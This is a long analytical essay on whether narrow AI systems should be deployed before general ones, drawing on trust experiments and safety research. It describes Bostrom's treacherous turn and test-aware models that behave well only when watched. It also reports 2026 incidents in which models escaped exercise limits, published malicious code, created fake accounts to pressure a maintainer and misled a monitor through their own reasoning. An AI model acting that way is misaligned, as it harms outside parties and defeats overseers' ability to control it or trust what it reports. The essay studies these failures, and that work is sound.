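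Regulators also use versions of the "no worse" rule. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the FDA's "substantial equivalence" as an example, and point out that such rules do not specify how much the judgement should count once new evidence comes in. The European Union has a similar rule for general-purpose models in a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the test. The two versions of Mythos 5 also had comparable scores, so benchmarks alone seem a weak basis for skipping an outside evaluation.

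### A new task

Suppose a company whose program is excellent at reading mammograms builds another to read chest X-rays. The first program's record is no reason to think the new one will miss pneumonia less often than the first missed cancer. But the company used the same engineers, data checks and test procedures for both, and Zhao and colleagues count the quality of the development process among the things that can justify prior confidence.

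Suppose the company has built 20 medical image readers in the same way and none has turned out to have a dangerous fault. If 14% of programs built this way had such faults, the chance of finding none in 20 would be only about 5% (0.86^20). An assessor might therefore start with about 86% confidence that the next program has no dangerous fault. By the confidence-horizon calculation, that would support 90% confidence in a period ten times as long as the new program's own first clean period. The older programs provide useful evidence for a starting estimate, but the new program still has to build its own record.

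### A general system

The company could not use the same argument for a general chatbot, so any value of φ would be a guess. It would develop the chatbot by a very different process, with no labelled set of right answers that covers everything the chatbot will do. It also could not compare scenarios, because nobody has a list of what users will ask.

A narrow system's record also covers only the failures that the system is capable of. A system that reads mammograms can miss a cancer, but it cannot write malicious software or talk a lonely user into a bad investment. Even a billion correctly read mammograms would not reduce the doubt about whether a general system will do those things (the bottom row of the table). A general system may well read mammograms better than the narrow one, but testers can find that out only by testing it on mammograms.

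Pre-training gives a general-purpose model many abilities at once, so developers do not build these models by widening a narrow system in small steps. This is a problem for an advocate who might argue that each step could justify the next, as chest X-rays are added to the mammogram reader, then all medical images, then medical records, and so on.

### Whether each general system teaches developers about the next

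A general system's predecessor is a more promising source of evidence about it than a narrow system is. OpenAI relies on such evidence in its case for iterative deployment, arguing that if progress is continuous, developers learn from each release how to make the next system safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company notes that people in the field who expected continuous progress saw ChatGPT's release as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw it as a setback for safety.

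OpenAI's claim is only about steps from one general system to the next. Even if it is right, it does not show that we can learn about general systems from driverless cars or AI mammogram readers.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that AI will not go instantly from useless to all-powerful, but argues that "phase changes" can still occur between one model and the next, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He thinks several OpenAI releases, including GPT-4 and o1, may already have been phase changes, but he worries most about future ones. He expects that safety methods may fail at about the same time as failures become much more dangerous, because greater ability would be a major cause of both.

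Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment for now, as long as companies use it partly to work out when to stop. He would allow bolder steps when a company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off.

As a system's ability improves continuously, what it achieves can change suddenly. Suppose a harmful task takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. A developer who watched only for completed harm would see almost nothing from the first model and a serious problem two models later. A developer who examined failed attempts would have been warned much earlier, so OpenAI's approach depends on what developers look for as well as on how smoothly AI improves.

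### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario that begins with narrow systems. Driverless trucks and military drones occasionally kill people, and investigators blame errors of judgment by the software. Engineers make the software smarter, and accidents decline. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer, and critics who predicted disaster look foolish. Researchers then build a general system and test it in isolation. They find that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it, with catastrophic results.

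Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims once it is too strong to stop. In one version, the system cooperates strategically because people would shut it down if it revealed its aims.

Another version requires no early deception. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns him money, because those are the only methods it has. When it becomes capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of his brain would achieve the goal more reliably. The goal has not changed, and every earlier observation of good behavior was accurate, but all of them were made before the system had that option.

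Some critics reply that today's chatbots are already general and mostly do what people want, and that nothing suggests they are only pretending until they gain power. This is a fair objection to treating Bostrom's story as a description of current models. But he also predicts good behavior at this stage, so good behavior alone cannot show whether he is right about later systems.

### Why low-stakes runs can leave a suspicion unchanged

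Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system behaves well only while the stakes are low, and a 90% chance that it is safe at any stakes. She watches n low-stakes runs, and all of them go well. If the system is safe, the chance of this result is 1. If it is waiting for higher stakes, the chance is also 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is waiting is now

(0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

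The answer does not depend on the number of runs, so the suspicion is still 10% after a million runs. For comparison, the table's middle column shows a 10% suspicion of an ordinary fault, which would cause a failure in one run in 100.

| Clean low-stakes runs | Suspicion of an ordinary fault | Suspicion that it misbehaves only at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 10% |
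| 1,000 | Under 0.001% | 10% |

A perfect record can even increase the suspicion that a system is trying to win trust. Suppose a safe but imperfect system would make a visible mistake in one run in 1,000, while a system trying to win trust would be careful enough to make none. After 1,000 runs without a mistake, an initial suspicion of 10% rises to about 23%.

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a system behaves well when the stakes are low but misbehaves when it believes they are high. They can reduce this suspicion by making low-stakes tests look like high-stakes ones. If each test has a 30% chance of convincing such a system that the stakes are real, and it then misbehaves, ten clean tests lower the probability from 10% to about 0.3%. If the chance is only 2% per test, ten clean tests leave it at about 8%. Ten tests may also be little better than one if the same clue shows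 the system that all of them are tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, has acknowledged this problem in its own work. It tested three of Anthropic's models on safety research and found no sabotage, but warned that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not detect this.

### The incidents of 2026

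In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

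Anthropic describes the conduct as reckless. The models kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could cause harm, and they tended to interpret signs that they were on the real internet in ways that let them continue. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

These findings give some support to OpenAI's view. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both problems in its models, including a model that reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business. Developers also learned of the incidents in time to respond, and Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots".

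But the company's tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A long record of ordinary use would not have covered that combination either. The models therefore had a failure that appeared only under particular conditions, as in Bostrom's story, but they had no plan to wait for those conditions.

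The lack of concealment in these four incidents is weak evidence against strategic behavior. Even if half of all such incidents involved concealment, a sample of four would include none about 6% of the time. Anthropic also found the incidents by searching records of what its models had done, so it was less likely to find one that a model had hidden well.

AISI discovered a separate incident in July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports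 that this caused no real-world harm. This model did try to deceive outsiders, although AISI's investigators think it was most likely trying to complete its task.

### What the model said and what it did

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

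Evidence can therefore fail to carry over between two uses of the same model. Even if a chatbot gave sensible answers to a million ethical questions, its owner would still know little about how it behaves during a long, difficult task with nobody watching. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work less well in that setting.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. When GPT-5.5 held back, the reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, not the harm an attack would do. Järviniemi and colleagues think this might partly explain why more capable successors attacked more often. GPT-5.5 may have made no attempts partly because it was unable to, in which case its results were a poor guide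 to a model that could overcome the obstacles. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because the model usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic's newer models attacked less in both organizations' simulations. The table compares four of them.

| Model | Any severely harmful action, in Anthropic's simulation | Tried to deliver malicious code, in AISI's simulation |
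|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the four on both tests, but the tests give very different impressions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and the software that ran its test tried to provoke bad behavior. A regulator who had seen only one column would have had trouble predicting the other.

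Progress has not been steady from one version to the next either. In Anthropic's test, the rate was 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. AISI separately measured how often models continued a sabotage attempt already under way, and found rates of 3% for Opus 4.6, 7% for Mythos Preview (an earlier Mythos model) and zero for Opus 4.7. These results make it hard to justify a high φ just because a model is newer.

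Järviniemi and colleagues also cannot say whether the newest models do better because they are better aligned or just because they are better at recognizing tests. In AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. If the newer models behave well only when they recognize a test, their good results, like the clean low-stakes runs, do not reduce the suspicion.

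There is some evidence of a real improvement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and gave it a broader set of exercises that teach a model to respect limits. This copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher scores mean more bias. Both came from the same partly trained model, so the exercises plausibly explain the difference. But Anthropic measured this in simulations too, so the scores don't show how either model would behave outside them.

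### What can carry over

A safety record applies only to the system and conditions that produced it, but the methods developed while building it can be useful elsewhere. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers use recordings of driverless cars to work out what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Anthropic and AISI investigated language models in a similar way, by returning to a point in a recorded run, changing one fact and letting the model continue. Findings about how people respond to AI can also apply to other systems, since wrong suggestions misled doctors in both the mammogram experiment and the language-model trial.

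Reporting systems can carry over as well. The European code requires companies to report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, and to keep the reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A regulator that has enforced similar deadlines for medical devices would already have forms, staff and experience with companies that report late. It would need a new definition of an incident, because a form designed for reporting missed cancers would not cover a fake account.

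Companies can also copy each other's practices, even if their models behave quite differently. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other AI developers to search their own test records as it had done. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one incident. It later scanned about 481 million and found no further case of similar severity.

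Inspectors of narrow systems learn to ask how many cases a figure is based on, who collected the data and what the seller left out. They could also learn to ask these questions by inspecting general systems directly, as METR, an independent evaluation organization, is doing. Anthropic agreed to give METR access for an initial eight weeks to employees and to records beyond the period of the incidents.

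Inspectors of general systems would need some new skills. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions. The program flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the program flagged about 50%. An inspector who had worked only with AI systems that read mammograms would never have encountered a system whose reasoning could mislead a check, and might reasonably have thought that more explanation always makes a check more reliable.

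## Whether people's trust passes from one system to another

The good record of an AI that reads mammograms is weak evidence about chatbots, but it could still make people trust chatbots more. The second half of premise 4 claims that once people have confidence in narrow systems, they will be more willing to trust general ones. The closest experiments do not test this directly. Some follow people as they use one AI for several tasks. Others tell people about a failure by one AI and then ask what they expect from another.

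### One assistant and three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults used an AI assistant for three tasks: spotting grammar mistakes, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to get 30% of answers right in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% on the pictures. Everyone did all three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next one right. They also gave an estimate before starting each task.

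People whose last estimate in one task was 10 points higher started the next task 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method, so they were not judging each task separately.

People also learned slowly within each task. The researchers asked them in advance how much a right or wrong answer would change their minds, which showed how firmly they held their starting beliefs. After each answer, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule.

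A simplified example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a woman normally expects an AI to get 60% of answers right, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get six of ten right. She then sees the AI get nine of ten picture questions right. By Bayes' rule she should now count 15 right answers out of 20, or 75%, but she moves only half as far, to 67.5%, which is 7.5 points above where she started. If 30% of that increase carries over, she begins the grammar task expecting about 62%.

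| Task | Real accuracy | Her first estimate | Her last estimate | Last estimate by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 90% | 60 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Grammar | 30% | 62.3 | 54.2 | 46.1 |
| Travel planning | 60% | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.1 |

She starts the grammar task expecting the AI to be more than twice as accurate as it will be. Most of that error comes from her normal starting estimate, and only about two points come from the picture questions. She then learns slowly, so much of the error remains. After watching the AI get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong, she still expects it to be right more than half the time.

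Even the figure of 3 to 4 points may overstate how much experience carries over, because some people are more optimistic about AI than others and give higher estimates throughout. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a first estimate 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, a last estimate 10 points higher on one task was associated with a first estimate only 0.4 points higher on the next, which was not statistically significant. This comparison probably understates the carryover. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high estimate will tend to finish it with a high one, but will probably start the third closer to their usual level, which lowers the result.

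The AI's real accuracy in the previous task is a better guide, because the random order of tasks determined it. Each extra 10 points of accuracy in that task raised people's first estimate in the next one by about 0.9 points. People who had just done the picture questions therefore started about 5 points higher than they would have after the grammar task. The simplified example gives a similar gap of 4.5 points for someone moving on to travel planning. However, the AI was always bad at grammar and good with pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its accuracy from the effect of the subject.

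A 5-point difference has little effect on reliance. People with higher estimates let the AI answer more often, but in the researchers' main model, 5 extra points would raise someone's chance of doing so only from 50% to about 52%. Trust in this experiment also carried over between tasks done by a single assistant. The argument for narrow systems depends on trust passing from a mammogram reader to a chatbot, which may have a different maker, name and purpose.

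### Why success at one task raises expectations for another

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about how an AI works can reasonably take success at one task as a hint about others. People do the same with each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about correcting grammar. You might expect her to be good at constructing sentences too, even if you have never asked her about it.

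AI abilities are not correlated in the way human abilities are. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) argues that people infer a single underlying ability from an AI's results and assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. In an experiment that rewarded accurate predictions, people relied heavily on how hard a task seemed for humans.

This habit could produce a lot of unjustified trust if narrow systems came first. Radiologists need years of training to read mammograms, so someone who hears that AI reads them well may conclude that AI can surely handle something easier, like advising a patient with a cough. The mammogram reader's record does not support that conclusion.

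In some settings, people may not treat failure at an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. People used it less when they saw more errors. If they had taken easy failures as a sign of general incompetence, errors on easy diagrams should have reduced their use more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant.

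Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in four experiments that people relied less on an algorithm after it made "blatant" mistakes, meaning ones that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. The two results are compatible if trust depends on how obvious a mistake is rather than how easy the task was. Both concern trust in the AI that made the mistake, so neither shows whether people also lose trust in other systems.

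### When one system fails

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people, on whether trust passes between separate systems. In one, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), and the second group rated a person in Kentucky on the same scale. The table gives the average ratings in this experiment and three similar ones.

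| Failure that participants read about | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks (participants worked or trained in technology) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The differences range from about a third to just over half of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. They could also affect behavior. Parents and expectant parents who read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), they averaged 3.97, compared with 2.93 for people who read about a human failure and considered applying through a human caseworker.

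Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. In the unemployment experiment, participants rated algorithms as far more similar to one another than people are, and this statistically accounted for most of the difference. Knowing more about AI had no effect.

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much anyone's trust fell. Participants might have expected more errors from algorithms to begin with. The researchers addressed this in the unemployment experiment by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong on average, and the gap remained.

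It is also debatable whether the participants were mistaken. The researchers consider the states' algorithms unlikely to be similar, because different contractors or agencies build them. But software is often copied. When hundreds of hospitals run the same sepsis program, a failure at one is highly relevant to the others, whereas no two caseworkers are copies of each other. So someone who doesn't know whether Kentucky bought the same program as Arkansas has some reason to worry.

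Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, also found in four experiments that people generalize more broadly from AI errors than from human ones. They attribute this to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. If they are right, a company that showed how it had fixed a fault might protect other systems' reputations as well as its own.

### When one assistant behaves badly

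The algorithms in the benefits experiments all did roughly the same job. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether bad behavior affects opinions of AI in general. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant with an important deadline approaching. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it followed the normal procedure for downloading software it needed.

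The 720 participants in the first study answered questions about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and the 684 participants answered questions about AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | After normal behavior | After sabotage |
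|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, sabotage by a chatbot assistant damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as sabotage by a human assistant damaged that of human assistants. In the second, an AI's sabotage made AIs in general look worse, while a human's sabotage barely affected opinions of humanity. Participants still rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally, so opinions of AI may have fallen further because they started higher.

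This is better evidence of spread than the benefits experiments because it includes a comparison with normal behavior. But participants rated moral character after reading a short story, and they did not have to decide whether to rely on anything. The researchers also excluded about 18% of the people they recruited, mainly for failing to identify the assistant as human or AI, so the results come from unusually attentive readers.

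In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people do several different tasks with the help of algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. The proposed reason is that they lost confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. This is closer to a bad chatbot putting patients off a good mammogram reader, although the experiment did not involve those products.

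De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, warns companies that when one AI system fails, people lose trust in others. One of his examples is Cruise, the driverless-car company whose vehicle dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

### Whether success spreads as well

The experiments on separate systems did not test whether one AI's success raises trust in others. Longoni and colleagues described only failures. Manoli and colleagues compared sabotage with ordinary work but not with a good deed, though they note that a good experience with one member of an unfamiliar group often makes people think better of the whole group. Longoni and colleagues found that people see AIs as outsiders in this sense, so one AI's success might also make people think better of other AIs.

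The two explanations for why one system's failure lowers trust in others have different implications for successes. If people think all algorithms are alike, a success by one should improve their opinion of the rest, just as a failure damages it. If they generalize because they think AI cannot learn from its mistakes, a failure should still damage their opinion of other systems, but a success need not improve it.

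The experiment with three tasks provides a little evidence, because people saw the same assistant do well and badly. Those who did the grammar task second had just used the AI for something it did better, and their first estimate was only about 2.6 points below their last one on the previous task. Those who did the picture questions second had just used it for something it did worse, and their first estimate was about 6.5 points above their last one. Bad impressions therefore faded more than good ones when people changed tasks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if failure always carried over more strongly than success, but it may only mean that people approach any new task with some optimism. The experiment also tested only one assistant, and people may be less forgiving toward a different company's product.

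Researchers could test premise 4 more directly by telling randomly assigned groups that an AI mammogram reader has an excellent record, a poor record or no record yet, and then letting everyone use a chatbot. Any difference in how much the groups relied on the chatbot would show how far trust or distrust carries over from one system to the other. If the researchers also varied the chatbot's accuracy, they would learn how quickly people correct trust that the chatbot has not earned.

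### One bad system among many good ones

If failures do spread more than successes, the reputation of AI depends heavily on its worst systems. Suppose a country has 100 narrow systems, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure serious enough to make the news. Each system averages one such failure per century, but the chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If people judge all AI by the latest failure, the other 99 systems will often lose trust because of a failure they had no part in.

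A single general system could make this spread of distrust much worse, because it has more ways to fail. The assistant in the experiment by Manoli and colleagues could sabotage an office, which an AI that only reads mammograms cannot do, and its behavior resembles that of Claude Mythos 5 in the AISI incident. This gives advocates of narrow systems another reason to delay general ones, since a delay would protect the narrow systems' reputation while they build a track record.

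But a narrow system can also reduce people's trust in other narrow systems. The benefits algorithms in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues each did one job, and so did the sepsis program that missed two-thirds of cases. A government that rushed dozens of poorly tested narrow tools into use could make people distrust the good ones, and perhaps general systems too. This is another reason to test narrow systems properly before deployment, although the testing would lengthen the first stage.

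### Trust won by mistake

If the advocates of starting with narrow systems are right, ten years of excellent mammogram reading by AI would make people trust chatbots. By the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, this trust is unwarranted if people would have trusted a worse chatbot just as much. The trust carried over from mammogram readers fails this test because nothing about the chatbot caused it. The policy would then have won public trust by encouraging people to make a bad inference from mammogram readers to chatbots.

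Even if the chatbot turned out to be good, the public would have had no way of knowing, and the same ten years would have made people just as willing to trust a dangerous one. They might also be slow to notice that it was dangerous. In the experiment with three tasks, people changed their estimates only half as much as they should have, even though they saw the correct answer after every question, and a chatbot's user often never learns whether its advice was right.

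An advocate could reply that the effect seems too small to be dangerous. A gap of 60 percentage points in accuracy changed people's expectations by only about 5 points, even with the same assistant. If the effect between separate systems is similarly weak, few people will trust a chatbot because they trust a mammogram reader. This reply answers the objection but also weakens premise 4, which depends on the carried-over trust being large enough to make a difference.

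A better way for trust to pass from narrow systems to general ones is through a regulator that tests both. People could come to trust the regulator that tested the mammogram readers, especially if it rejected bad ones and published the results. If it later approved a chatbot, they would have a reason to trust that chatbot, provided the regulator would have rejected a worse one. Their trust would then depend on the chatbot's quality. The regulator would still have to learn how to test general systems, and people might assume it could do so before it had learned.

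### Keeping judgments separate

Clear labels, accuracy figures for each task and independent approval might stop people from lumping AI systems together. The best evidence comes from another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, with 403 people. They told some participants that different contractors train the states' algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 4.64 and another person's at 4.45, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who did not get this explanation gave ratings of 5.28 and 4.39.

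The explanation was much more explicit than most labels, and participants gave their ratings straight after reading it. A few words on a product's packaging might have much less effect. In the second study by Manoli and colleagues, giving the AI at fault a name, Ezal, did not stop people from thinking worse of AIs in general.

Giving people accuracy figures has had mixed results. In the unemployment experiment, stating the average error rate did not close the gap, but that rate was for benefit calculations in general, not for the algorithm participants were judging. In experiments set in medicine, Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told people what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong. The warning reduced the influence of the AI's biases on people's decisions, particularly when the researchers presented the figure as a risk of error (such as "wrong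 in 10% of cases") instead of as accuracy (such as "right in 90% of cases"). This shows that figures can help people judge one system, but it does not show that they stop opinions about that system from spreading to another.

Human oversight strongly affected how likely people thought another failure was. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, people rated the chance that an algorithm in Ohio would fail at 5.39, but they rated the chance of a wrong decision at 4.30 if a person in Ohio would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. Yet human reviewers often miss an AI's mistakes, as the radiologists did when they received wrong suggestions. A company could therefore win back trust by promising oversight that does not work well.

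People can also judge a human and an AI separately when the two work together. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who had AI support. When the technician performed badly, their trust in him fell, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed from each other, so trust in the AI may also have fallen. The result also does not show that people would judge two AIs separately.

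None of these experiments told people that an independent body had approved a system. Approval might work better than a company's own label, since people trust independent experts more than AI companies. But it could cause confusion if people remembered only that a regulator had approved "AI". The approval notice would have to name the task, such as reading mammograms, and state that the approval covers nothing else.

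Methods that keep people's judgments of different AI systems separate would stop a chatbot's failures from reducing trust in a good mammogram-reading system, but they would also stop that system's success from increasing trust in the chatbot. An advocate of staged deployment who relies on these methods gives up most of the direct carry-over of trust in premise 4. General systems would then have to earn trust through their own results, or through approval from an institution that people had come to trust while it tested narrow systems.

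## Whether general systems can be held back in the meantime

Premise 5 is that developers and governments can keep general systems out of large-scale use while testers verify narrow ones and the public gains confidence in them. It is too late to do this with today's chatbots, because more than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, and withdrawing a product from them would be much harder than never releasing it. The premise could still hold for more capable systems that companies have not yet released, and in institutions such as hospitals, which decide what their staff may use.

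### General systems came first

The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and was still recruiting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time the researchers published their final results in early 2026, about half of US adults were using a chatbot. The best independent tests of Epic's sepsis programs and Waymo's cars came just as late.

Narrow systems were in use long before general ones. The FDA authorized its first medical device with AI 27 years before ChatGPT came out, and better trials in that period might have given narrow systems a solid record by 2022. A delay helps only if somebody uses it for testing, and the same would have applied to the longer wait that Hassabis says he would have preferred.

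### Rivals, markets and falling costs

A company that holds back alone may delay its own sales much more than it delays the public's access. Alexander (2023) points out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. OpenAI also kept moving quickly. It released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for Bing in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards.

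By 2026 there was far more money at stake. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and the comparison disappointed some OpenAI investors. On these figures, OpenAI's revenue covered just over a third of its second-quarter costs of about $19 billion, and it needs investors, who want growth, to fund the rest.

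General models also have a cost advantage, because a company can sell one model in many markets. Suppose a general model costs $500 million to develop and its owner sells it for 1,000 different tasks. A thousand narrow systems at $2 million each would cost $2 billion, or four times as much. But if a regulator required a $5 million trial for every task, the general model would cost $5.5 billion in total and the narrow systems $7 billion, only 27% more. Serious testing requirements would therefore weaken one of the main commercial reasons for preferring general models.

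The advantage of general models over specialized products varies by task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation app, which used to take specialized work. They contrast this with driving, where developers could not let cars learn freely from their mistakes, and progress took more than two decades. General models are most likely to replace specialized products where errors do little harm.

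Falling costs make any delay harder to maintain. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $1 to reach today would cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. Some costs have fallen faster. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

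These are costs of running a model, so they matter most once someone has published one that anybody can download. After a two-year wait, many more organizations could afford to run that model, and a leading company would protect very little by still withholding an equally capable one. OpenAI faced a similar situation when outsiders published their own copy of GPT-2.

### Whether early releases use up the time for safety work

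OpenAI defends iterative deployment partly by arguing that people and institutions adapt better to gradual change. Alexander replies that this is an argument for going slowly. He says a company that believed this argument would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and then release the next. OpenAI was moving on to its third major product within months, when in his view nobody thought society had even partly adapted to the first.

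Alexander says that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years left before AI becomes dangerous, because the research that produces them also brings later systems closer. In 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control it. He thought the forecasters had overreacted, so the real loss was probably smaller.

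Deployment also speeds up development. A successful product brings in revenue and investment for the next model, and shows rivals that the market is worth entering. The first stage of a gradual release can therefore shorten the later stages, where caution matters most.

OpenAI's answer is that researchers learn faster when they have real systems to study, a point it repeated in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). A few employees had been using a model designed to work on its own for long periods, and they saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sessions, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that developers learn from use. But these users all worked for OpenAI, so it also suggests that a company can learn a great deal before it releases anything.

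Alexander guesses at three fuller versions of OpenAI's case. In the first, which is about racing, careful developers are supposed to be two years ahead of careless ones and able to give up that lead only once. Pausing just before dangerous systems arrive would be worth more than pausing now, because researchers would spend the two extra years with something close to the real threat instead of with weak chatbots. So the careful developers should keep going for now.

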